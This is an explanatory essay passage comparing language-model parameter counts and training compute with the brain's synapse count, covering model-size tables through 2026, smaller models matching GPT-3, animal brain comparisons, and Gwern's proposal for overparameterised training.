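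At the largest sizes, later developers built almost only mixture-of-experts models, so a fair record needs separate columns for total and active parameters. The most recent figures come from companies that let anyone download their models' weights. Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025) gives both counts for the French company's previous flagship, and DeepSeek (2026) does so for its V4 models. Franzen (2026), *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, gives both for Mistral's next flagship. The largest of these models is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Its official download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, gives the total, and a news report, 问舟 (2026), *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, gives the active count.

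| Released | Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 175 billion | published |
| January 2021 | Switch Transformer | 1.6 trillion | a small fraction | published |
| October 2021 | Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 530 billion | published |
| April 2022 | PaLM | 540 billion | 540 billion | published |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 1 to 1.8 trillion | unknown | outside estimates |
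| July 2024 | Llama 3 | 405 billion | 405 billion | published |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | published |
| July 2025 | Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | published |
| December 2025 | Mistral Large 3 | 675 billion | 41 billion | published |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | published |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | published |
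| July 2026 | Kimi K3 (updated in October as K3.1 Pro) | 2.8 trillion | about 104 billion | published; active count from press |
| October 2026 | Mistral Large 4 | 1 trillion | 49 billion | published |

The gap between total parameters and 100 trillion shrank from a factor of 571 in 2020 to about 36. The gap for active parameters, the ones a model uses on each token, grew because GPT-3 used more per token than any 2026 model in the table. Even Kimi K3.1 Pro uses only about a 960th of 100 trillion. The total is the better comparison for how much a network could store, and the active count is better for how much work it does. Most of a brain's synapses are also idle at any one moment.

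Language models grew far more slowly than forecasters expected in 2020 and 2021. GPT-3 had 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2, but the largest published total grew only sixteenfold over the next six years. David Shapiro's forecast assumed one doubling a year from the Switch Transformer, which implied 51 trillion parameters in 2026. If the largest published total keeps growing sixteenfold every six years, it will reach 100 trillion in about 2034.

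快科技's *DeepSeek V4.1 Pro或为2万亿参数* (2026) cites a report by the news site The Information that DeepSeek was training a model with 2 trillion parameters and planned one with 8 trillion. The article gives no date for the larger model, whose parameter count would be about a twelfth of the commonly cited 100 trillion synapses. It also lists Baidu's Ernie 5.0 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max among the Chinese models that already exceed 2 trillion parameters.

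The table leaves out the most capable models of 2026 because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not publish the sizes of their leading Claude, GPT and Gemini models. The published sizes therefore show what open developers chose to build, and the closed companies may have built larger models.

### Systems that did reach 100 trillion parameters

Engineers worked several times with networks that had about as many parameters as the brain has synapses, but they never tested whether such a network would be as capable as a brain. Cerebras filled its system with what Feldman called "synthetic parameters" to check that the hardware could handle them. He told Wired that the company had not trained a model, because it built infrastructure and no model of that size existed.

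BaGuaLu, the 174-trillion-parameter system of 2021, came closer. Its developers presented it as a way to train "brain scale" models on a new Chinese Sunway supercomputer. They trained networks of 14.5 trillion parameters at over 10¹⁸ FLOP/s and showed that the machine could also run training for 174 trillion. This showed that the memory, the communication between processors and the software all worked, but it gave little indication of ability, which depends on completing the training. At 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, a dense model with 100 trillion parameters would take 38,000 years to train with the 1.2 × 10³⁰ FLOP that the Chinchilla rule requires. BaGuaLu's networks were mixture-of-experts models, which need much less computation, but a full training run would still have been out of reach.

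The remaining example is Persia, a system for training recommendation models, which choose the video or product to show next. The Chinese video company Kuaishou and researchers at ETH Zurich described it in 2021. It handled up to 100 trillion parameters. More than 99.99% of the parameters in such a model can belong to a lookup table, which holds a short list of numbers for each user, item or category. To make a prediction, the model looks up the few rows it needs and passes them to a small network. Adding a million users makes the table larger but doesn't make the network more capable.

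### GPT-3's scores from much smaller models

In October 2022, Altman proposed to OpenAI's board that the company release a model with roughly GPT-3's capability that could run on consumer hardware. He did so in an email that became public through a lawsuit and that Willison quotes. A home computer with 16 gigabytes of free memory could hold 8 billion parameters at two bytes each, so the plan depended on developers soon being able to match GPT-3 with a network about a twentieth of its size. The argument from brain size, by contrast, implied that better results would require larger networks.

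Some much smaller models later outscored GPT-3 on some tests. GPT-3 scored 43.9% on the exam questions of MMLU. Alibaba's 2025 technical report on its Qwen3 models gives 52.8% for a version with 0.6 billion parameters, about 290 times fewer than GPT-3. According to Stanford's 2025 AI Index report, the smallest model to exceed 60% on MMLU was PaLM in 2022, with 540 billion parameters, and Microsoft's Phi-3-mini in 2024, with 3.8 billion, a 142-fold reduction.

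These ratios probably overstate the gain. MMLU's questions have been on the web since 2020, so newer models may have seen some of them in training, and developers of small models choose text that resembles textbooks, which helps on exams. On the common-sense test HellaSwag, the comparison with Mistral 7B gives only a 25-fold reduction in size. A tiny model also cannot hold as many facts, so one that matches GPT-3 on an exam may not match it on obscure names and dates. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, Qwen3's smallest version could memorise about 270 megabytes, compared with 79 gigabytes for GPT-3.

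Researchers at Tsinghua University tried to measure ability per parameter more systematically in *Densing Law of LLMs*, published in 2025. They trained a family of reference models and fitted a curve of test score against size. For any other model, they used the curve to estimate how large a reference model would need to be to get the same score, then divided that size by the model's actual size to get its density. A model with 1 billion parameters that scores as well as a 3-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3. Among open models released since 2023, the highest density doubled about every three and a half months.

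The reduction from PaLM to Phi-3-mini closely fits that rate, with about seven halvings in two years. The reduction from GPT-3 to the smallest Qwen3 model was half as fast, with about eight halvings in five years. This slower rate is a minimum, because an equally small model may have passed GPT-3's score earlier. Developers can also raise the density measure, like the test scores it uses, by training for the tests. Even so, a hundredfold reduction in the size needed for a given score is as large as the increase in size from GPT-2 to GPT-3.

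In August 2025, OpenAI released the kind of model Altman had proposed. Its gpt-oss-20b has 21 billion parameters, of which 3.6 billion are active at a time, and runs in 16 gigabytes of memory. OpenAI reported that it did about as well on common tests as o3-mini, a reasoning model it had released that January. Both models were far more capable than GPT-3.

### Larger and smaller models of 2026

Size still matters, especially for knowledge, as DeepSeek's account of its two V4 models suggests. The smaller model has about a sixth of the larger one's parameters. DeepSeek says it reasons nearly as well and does equally well on simple agent tasks (jobs that take several steps and the use of software tools), but that the larger model has the richest world knowledge of any open model. This fits the view that extra parameters mainly help a model store facts.

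Comparisons between companies show less of a pattern. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of realistic command-line tasks, Mistral reports a score of 41% for its 1-trillion-parameter Large 4 and 21% for Kimi K3, which is almost three times as large. On FrontierCode 2.0, which measures whether a software project's maintainer would accept a model's changes, Large 4 scored 19.7% and Kimi K3 scored 17.3%. Mistral published these figures to promote its model, so the choice of tests may favour it.

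The clearest evidence comes from models that improved without growing. Mistral's preview version of Large 4 scored 28% on Terminal-Bench. Three more weeks of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and a program rewards success, raised the score to 41% before the company released the weights in late October (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). Moonshot AI did the same on a larger scale, building K3.1 Pro from the same network as Kimi K3 with much more of this training. The company reports that K3.1 Pro scored 61.2% on its own test of long programming tasks, up from 55.95% for K3. In Agent Arena, which scores models on real users' sessions, K3.1 Pro was 5.1% better than the average model, while K3 was 0.9% better.

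The old reasoning still appears in the press. *3万亿级参数规模，全球最大开源AI大模型上新* (刘, 2026), a Chinese news report on K3.1 Pro, says that more parameters let a model fit more knowledge into its "brain", so that it knows more, thinks more deeply and answers more accurately. But K3.1 Pro is more accurate than K3, though it has no more parameters.

### What the strongest models did, and with how much compute

In 2020, GPT-3 struggled with five-digit addition. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The newsletter Understanding AI reported that Alpöge found it with the company's AI, Claude. Alpöge guided the approach but said Claude had far outpaced him near the end. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community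 certified it the next day.

Scores on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, rose almost as quickly. When Epoch introduced the benchmark's hardest tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. In September 2026 the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

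In 2023, Altman told Fridman that he would not consider a system a superintelligence unless it could add greatly to scientific knowledge, and that building one would require important ideas that were still missing. Gwern came closer to the eventual timing in the same 2022 essay in which he predicted that dense models would stop growing. He named mathematics as a possible surprise and thought automated theorem proving might be about to improve suddenly.

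Nobody outside these companies knows how many parameters their models have. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study of scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, did give a limit on compute. He wrote on 4 December 2026 that most Claude models released that year took under 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and that public estimates had typically been too high. That limit is about 320 times GPT-3's training compute but less than the 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP of Fridman's cheapest brain-sized model. It is a 12,000th of what the Chinchilla rule requires for such a model and a 100,000th of the median in Cotra's short-horizon hypothesis.

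Kaplan's figure also limits how large those models are likely to be. At 20 training tokens per parameter, 10²⁶ FLOP is enough to train a model with about 0.9 trillion active parameters, less than a hundredth of 100 trillion. Developers now use more tokens per parameter, which would make the active count lower still, though the total could be much higher in a mixture-of-experts model. Kaplan wrote "most", so some released models took more compute, and the figure does not cover models that Anthropic has not released.

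Developers of open models work at a similar scale. According to Franzen, Mistral trained Large 4 in about two months on 4,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips. Each chip can do about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, so the run could have used at most about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP at that precision. It probably used much less, since chips rarely run at full speed.

### Human abilities that models still lack

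Large language models still learn much less efficiently than people. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, or about 3,700 lifetimes of reading, compared with 75 for GPT-3 by the same count. The extra text produced a much better model but widened the gap between how machines and children learn.

People also keep learning as they work. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, and it handles new information by keeping it in its input or in notes it can look up. In 2022 Gwern expected large models to learn continually if their training never stopped. In a note added in 2025, he wrote that research still supported the idea but that nobody was using it in practice.

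Language models also trail people in physical skill. In November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave general-purpose language models control of a simulated humanoid robot and set it ten tasks. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. The models were not built for robotics, and specialised systems do better in settings they have trained for, but people don't need a separate system for physical tasks such as walking across a room.

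Models are also unreliable on long practical jobs. In Kimi's comparison on Terminal-Bench 4.0, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4%, K3.1 Pro 65.7% and GPT-6 Astra 58.2%, so each failed at least a third of the tasks. The comparison includes no human score. An ordinary person would fail most jobs at a command line, so a skilled engineer would be a fairer standard, and could also notice a mistake the next day and fix it.

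## Why could models with far fewer parameters than the brain has synapses do so much?

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 1/36 of the 100 trillion synapses commonly attributed to the brain, yet it writes software that most people could not. There are several possible explanations. Models may make up for their smaller size by training for much longer or by learning with a better method than brains use. Brains may have far more synapses than they need, or the extra synapses may provide abilities that models still lack. Comparisons with other animals give a rough check on how much size alone explains.

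### Bees, hedgehogs and parrots

A tongue-in-cheek forum post from 2023 proposed measuring neural networks in bees. A honeybee has about 140,000 neurons in its mushroom bodies, the part of an insect's brain most like a cortex. At 7,000 synapses each, that makes about a billion synapses, so a billion parameters equal one bee. By this measure, GPT-3 is 175 bees, similar to a hedgehog or a quail. PaLM is 540 bees, similar to a chinchilla, and the human neocortex is 140,000 bees.

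This calculation applies the human average of 7,000 synapses per neuron to every animal. At 1,000 per neuron, which another forecaster assumes for cats and ravens, GPT-3 would have as many parameters as 1,250 bees have synapses. Either way, the ranking is a poor guide to what GPT-3 can do. It can write a passable news article, which a hedgehog can't, but it can't find food in the dark as a hedgehog does.

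Neuron counts predict more among animals. AI Impacts' *Investigation into the relationship between neuron count and intelligence* (2019) compared birds with primates. Their lineages separated over 300 million years ago, and their brains have very different designs. The primate neocortex has six layers, with neurons in columns, while birds have clusters of neurons and no layers. If primates did much better than birds with the same number of neurons, brain design would probably be the reason.

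The study used two animals with about 3 billion neurons, the squirrel monkey and the blue-and-yellow macaw, and two with about 1.5 billion, the owl monkey and the grey parrot. AI Impacts collected reports of their behaviour in the wild and wrote descriptions that, where possible, hid which animals were birds. Then 77 online workers and a panel of six rated how complex the thinking behind each behaviour seemed.

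Tool use separated the animals most clearly. Both of the larger-brained animals use tools in the wild, and the online workers rated them about 3.6 points above the smaller-brained ones, more than twice the largest gap in any other category. Results in the other categories were mixed. For example, the owl monkey scored higher on navigation and choice of shelter than the macaw, which has twice as many neurons. Neither birds nor primates scored higher overall. The macaw's brain weighs about the same as the owl monkey's, so only the number of neurons predicted tool use in this pair.

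This is weak evidence, since the survey covers only four animals and the raters were not experts. Grey parrots can learn to use tools in captivity, so the lack of reports from the wild may mean only that few people have watched them there. Neuron counts are also a poor guide to intelligence in some well-known cases. An elephant has about three times as many neurons as a person, but most of them are in the cerebellum, and its cortex has only a third as many as a person's. The long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its cortex, more than twice the human number, but it is not generally considered twice as intelligent.

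Synapse counts predict animals' abilities as well as they do partly because the animals all learn in similar circumstances, each from a single lifetime of experience. A language model is trained on text that would take a person thousands of lifetimes to read.

### Training for longer

In a 2022 essay, a forecaster argued that ability depends mainly on the total amount of computation that goes into learning:

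ability ∝ P = C × T,

where C is the number of operations the network performs in each step and T is the number of steps. For an animal, training means everything the brain computes before it matures. A honeybee's billion synapses, working up to 100 times a second for the million seconds it takes to grow up, perform 10¹⁷ operations. The forecaster made similar estimates for other brains and set them beside published figures for networks.

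| Brain or network | Operations during learning |
|---|---|
| Honeybee | 10¹⁷ |
| Cat | 2 × 10²¹ |
| Raven | 2 × 10²² |
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10²³ |
| Chinchilla | 6 × 10²³ |
| Human language areas | 10²⁴ |
| Whole human brain | 10²⁵ |

GPT-3 therefore ranks well above a raven rather than beside a hedgehog. On this view, size and time are interchangeable, so a network with a hundredth as many connections can match a larger one by training for a hundred times as many steps. GPT-3 did roughly that by reading for about 75 lifetimes. The forecaster's figure for the human brain is ten times the one Cotra used, which matters little on a scale of eight orders of magnitude.

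The table's order looks sensible, but the forecaster picked the examples and judged their intelligence by general impression. Whether GPT-3 belongs above a raven depends on which abilities count, since ravens make tools and plan ahead, and GPT-3 writes essays.

Comparing two language models, Gopher and Chinchilla, tests the formula more strictly. DeepMind trained both with about the same compute, but Chinchilla scored higher because it was a smaller network trained on more text. The forecaster had allowed for this by assuming that developers match a network's capacity to the amount of data. Under that assumption, total compute roughly determines ability, though the split between network size and text still makes a visible difference.

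Another forum member pointed out that the trade also has a lower limit. Training adjusts the random values a network starts with. A large network is likely to contain, by chance, a small group of connections that already roughly suits the task, which researchers call a winning ticket. Training strengthens that group, and engineers can often remove most of the other connections afterwards. A network that is too small may not contain a winning ticket, and then more training of the usual kind won't produce one. Finding a good starting point would require a search, which can take far more computation.

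The scaling law of 2020 also implies that longer training can make up for some difference in size, but could not make a network of GPT-3's size predict text as well as a very large one. With unlimited training text, the formula gives GPT-3 a loss of 1.57, down from 1.66, and a model with 100 trillion parameters a loss of 0.96.

Later models fit the forecaster's view fairly well. Llama 3, with 405 billion parameters, took about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, more than three times the figure for a human brain. It was better than most people at school exams and much worse at learning a new job. The forecaster did not expect compute alone to be enough, since new algorithms might also be needed, and gave a 75% chance of human-level AI by 2032. The formula explains why small networks can know and do so much, but not why their abilities are so uneven.

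### Hinton's reading

In CBS News' *Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks of advanced AI* (2023), Geoffrey Hinton compared a trillion connections in the largest chatbots with 100 trillion in the brain. He thought the chatbots' greater knowledge suggested "a much better way of getting knowledge into those connections." In an interview reported by Fortune (2023), he put the network behind ChatGPT at 500 billion to a trillion connections and said GPT-4 knows "hundreds of times more" than any one person.

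Taken literally, Hinton's figures mean that a model with a hundredth of the connections and, say, 300 times the knowledge stores 30,000 times as much per connection. His explanation is backpropagation, the usual procedure for correcting a network's parameters during training. In a panel discussion published that November by CBMM (2023), an MIT centre for research on intelligence, he added that engineers can make many identical copies of a digital network. The copies can read different texts at the same time and pool what they learn, which brains cannot do. He thought digital intelligence might be a better form of intelligence that evolution could not produce because it uses so much energy.

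For 50 years Hinton had believed that making AI more like the brain would make it work better, but by 2023 he no longer did. Gwern's essay *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, published in June 2026, gives some support for Hinton's view of backpropagation. Researchers have proposed many learning rules that a brain could plausibly use, but all of them do worse than backpropagation or, at best, about as well.

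But holding more knowledge than a person is weak evidence of a better learning method if the model was trained on far more text. A person would need about 3,700 lifetimes to read Llama 3's training text. If the model holds several hundred times as much knowledge as one person, it learned less from each page than the person did. Hinton's comparison also assumes that the brain uses all of its synapses' storage capacity. If Zheng and Meister are right that a person learns only a few gigabytes in a lifetime, most of that capacity is unused, and dividing knowledge by the number of synapses makes the brain's learning method look worse than it is.

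### How little data people need

A 12-year-old has heard about 100 million words, while Llama 3 trained on more than 100,000 times as much text. At the CBMM panel, Hinton addressed the objection that models need far more data than people do. He said that researchers used to compare an MIT undergraduate with a network that knew nothing, which was unfair because the student brings years of experience to any new task. He argued that a trained language model and the student differ much less in how many examples they need to learn a new task.

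There is good evidence that people rely on what they already know. In 2018 Rachit Dubey and colleagues changed the graphics of a simple video game so that players could no longer recognise objects, ladders or dangers by sight. Players took under two minutes to finish the original game and more than 20 to finish the hardest version, where many resorted to memorising moves.

Prior knowledge does not fully explain why people learn from fewer examples than models do. A programmer can learn a new programming language from a book or a single teacher, while a trained language model typically needs far more examples to become good at one. People also cannot have inherited most of their knowledge, because the human genome holds less than a gigabyte, too little to specify the strengths of trillions of synapses. But the genome could hold rules for learning, and drives such as curiosity, that help people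 learn more from each experience.

Another reply is that children receive far more data than the number of words they encounter suggests, because they also see. By one estimate, each of the million fibres in an optic nerve carries about 10 bits per second. Over the 200 million seconds a child is awake before age 12, and with a fifth added for the second eye, that comes to 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 15 times the information in the largest published training sets. Gwern answers that most of this input is predictable, as it is when someone sits in front of a screen for an hour. He also notes that blind and deaf people often have normal reasoning ability, which would be hard to explain if human intelligence depended on how much people see or hear.

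### Gwern's proposal

Gwern puts GPT-3 at about 0.1 trillion parameters and the brain, very loosely, at 100 trillion. If each synapse is equivalent to many parameters, as some neuroscientists' results imply, GPT-3 could have less than 1/100,000 of the brain's capacity. He asks what 99,999 other things a brain could be doing that would each take a whole GPT-3. Even if the fraction is closer to a thousandth, brains still seem to use their synapses very wastefully.

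Gwern proposes that the brain's extra synapses are useful. Language models memorise enormous amounts of text and then make baffling mistakes on problems that differ slightly from it. People forget most of what they read, and nearly all of their early childhood, but they cope better with unfamiliar problems. A very large network learning from little data is overparameterised, meaning that it has many more parameters than it needs to fit that data. Gwern proposes that memorising too much prevents a network from finding the general rule behind its examples, and that an overparameterised network can overcome this problem.

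The idea builds on grokking, an effect that researchers at OpenAI described after training small networks on simple arithmetic. A network soon memorised every example but still got nearly all new problems wrong. When they kept training it long after it seemed to have stopped learning, it sometimes began to solve the new problems. One cause is weight decay, a rule that steadily shrinks all the parameters. Memorising needs large, precisely set values, so the shrinking makes the memorised solution unstable. A general rule for arithmetic is simpler and still works with smaller values.

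Gwern wants to produce this effect deliberately in a language model by alternating between large corrections, which knock the network out of a memorised solution, and small ones, which let it settle into a better one. The jump is called "catapulting". Extra parameters matter because a very large network has many smooth paths between good solutions, so a jump is less likely to ruin what the network has learned. Gwern compares the small corrections and the shrinking of weights to sleep, when, according to one theory, the brain weakens all its synapses together.

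He suggests a dense model with more than 10 trillion parameters, and possibly more than 100 trillion, trained on about 100 million carefully chosen words. Networks in grokking experiments are often several orders of magnitude larger than the task seems to require, so he multiplies about a trillion parameters for GPT-4 by 100, which gives roughly 100 trillion. A separate theory of why tiny changes to a picture can fool image classifiers suggests that the classifiers are at least a hundred times too small. Neither calculation is based on counting synapses. Both are very rough, and the match with the popular synapse count is partly luck.

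Researchers can begin testing the idea with models much smaller than the brain. Gwern would start with arithmetic, setting aside the hardest 0.1% of problems for the final test. He would then try many training schedules and look for one under which errors on those hard problems fall faster as models grow, even if average scores are worse at first. If he found one, researchers could examine the network to see whether it had learned a real method of calculation. A similar test would be to train small image classifiers and check whether they resist deliberately misleading pictures.

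Results so far are not encouraging. In *Overtraining as the path to human-like AI*, Goedecke points to BabyLM, a yearly contest to train language models on about as many words as a child hears. After four years, no entrant has shown a leap in general ability. He also cites a 9-billion-parameter model that trained on limited data without any big jump. He expects Gwern to answer that these models were far too small or did not train for long enough. That answer may be right, but it means that a failed small experiment is only weak evidence against the proposal.

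### How much data could extra parameters save?

One critic used the Chinchilla formula to argue that size cannot explain how little data people need. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the loss as a sum:

loss = E + A / N^0.34 + B / D^0.28

N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens, and E, A and B are constants. The second term is the error due to limited size, and the third is the error due to limited text. When a developer splits compute between size and text in the best way, the size term is 0.28/0.34, or about 0.82, times the text term, so the two add up to about 1.82 times the text term.

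With infinitely many parameters, the size term disappears. The text term can then grow by a factor of 1.82 without increasing the loss, so the developer can cut the text by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5. People learn from a thousand to a million times less data than models do, so a gap of at least a hundredfold would remain even with unlimited parameters.

Gwern replied that the formula describes one way of training, on ordinary text, with settings that Hoffmann and colleagues chose to save computation. Researchers have improved on it by about a factor of ten by training repeatedly on the same text, using stronger weight decay and combining several models. He regards the formula as a loose lower bound on how efficiently networks can learn.

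The formula can't rule out a new training method, especially at sizes thousands of times larger than any in the original experiments. But the critic's calculation refutes the simpler idea that brains learn quickly just because they are big. The proposal works only if catapulting changes how loss falls with more data, and nobody has yet shown that it does for language.

### Abilities the extra synapses may provide

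Sceptics accept that models know a great deal. They argue that GPT-3 already matched people at its one task, predicting text, but that most of the brain is used for tasks GPT-3 never attempted. Physical skill, continual learning and reliable judgement over weeks could all need more capacity than current networks have.

Driving may be an example of a small network making up for its size with more data. A teenager learns to drive in a few dozen hours, while Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles while supervising the company's software. The computer in many of those cars has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 32 billion parameters at 4 bits each. The brain has several thousand times as many synapses, though weight sharing makes the real gap smaller. A larger network might need fewer miles, and one forum writer argues that the size limit is a main reason self-driving needs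 so much data. But Waymo's cars have driven some 200 million miles without a human driver, so driving does not require a network anywhere near the brain's size.

Brain injuries also suggest that people don't need all their synapses. Gwern notes that children who lose half of the brain early in life can recover to a surprising degree. But half a brain still has hundreds of times as many synapses as GPT-3 has parameters, so these recoveries don't show that a few trillion parameters would be enough.

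Some sceptics think AI is held back by its learning method rather than its size. One such researcher guesses that, with the brain's algorithm, developers could train a human-level AI from scratch on something like a single gaming graphics card. A critic replied that nearly all known methods for learning from less data, such as letting a model practise inside its own simulation of the world, take more computation. The critic estimated that the necessary compute was at least a thousand times what the best gaming card provides.

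### Predictions for a real 100-trillion-parameter model

The expected results depend on which explanation is correct and on how developers train the model. The table compares ordinary training on 2,000 trillion tokens, as the Chinchilla rule requires, with Gwern's plan to train for a long time on about 100 million words.

| Explanation | Ordinary training, 2,000 trillion tokens | Long training, 100 million words |
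|---|---|---|
| Ability follows training compute | Far beyond people, with about 100,000 times a brain's lifetime compute | No better than smaller models with the same compute, and probably worse |
| Backpropagation is better than the brain's method | Knows vastly more than any person | Limited by how little it has read |
| Brains benefit from being overparameterised | Remembers a great deal but still makes odd mistakes | Forgetful, but handles new problems as people do |
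| Models lack size | Gains at least some of the missing abilities | Learns somewhat more from each example |
| Models lack the brain's learning method | Still learns slowly from experience | Memorises the text and learns little else |

Ordinary training would cost about $18 trillion at 2020 prices, so nobody will run that experiment soon. Training on little text would be much cheaper. One pass through 100 million words, or about 125 million tokens, takes 6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per token × 1.25 × 10⁸ tokens = 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, about a quarter of GPT-3's training compute. Goedecke reports an AI model's estimate of $3 billion to $10 billion for the whole plan, which would pay for thousands of passes. He thinks the harder problem may be persuading a company to continue, because the model could go weeks or months without improving on new text before anyone knew whether the plan had worked.
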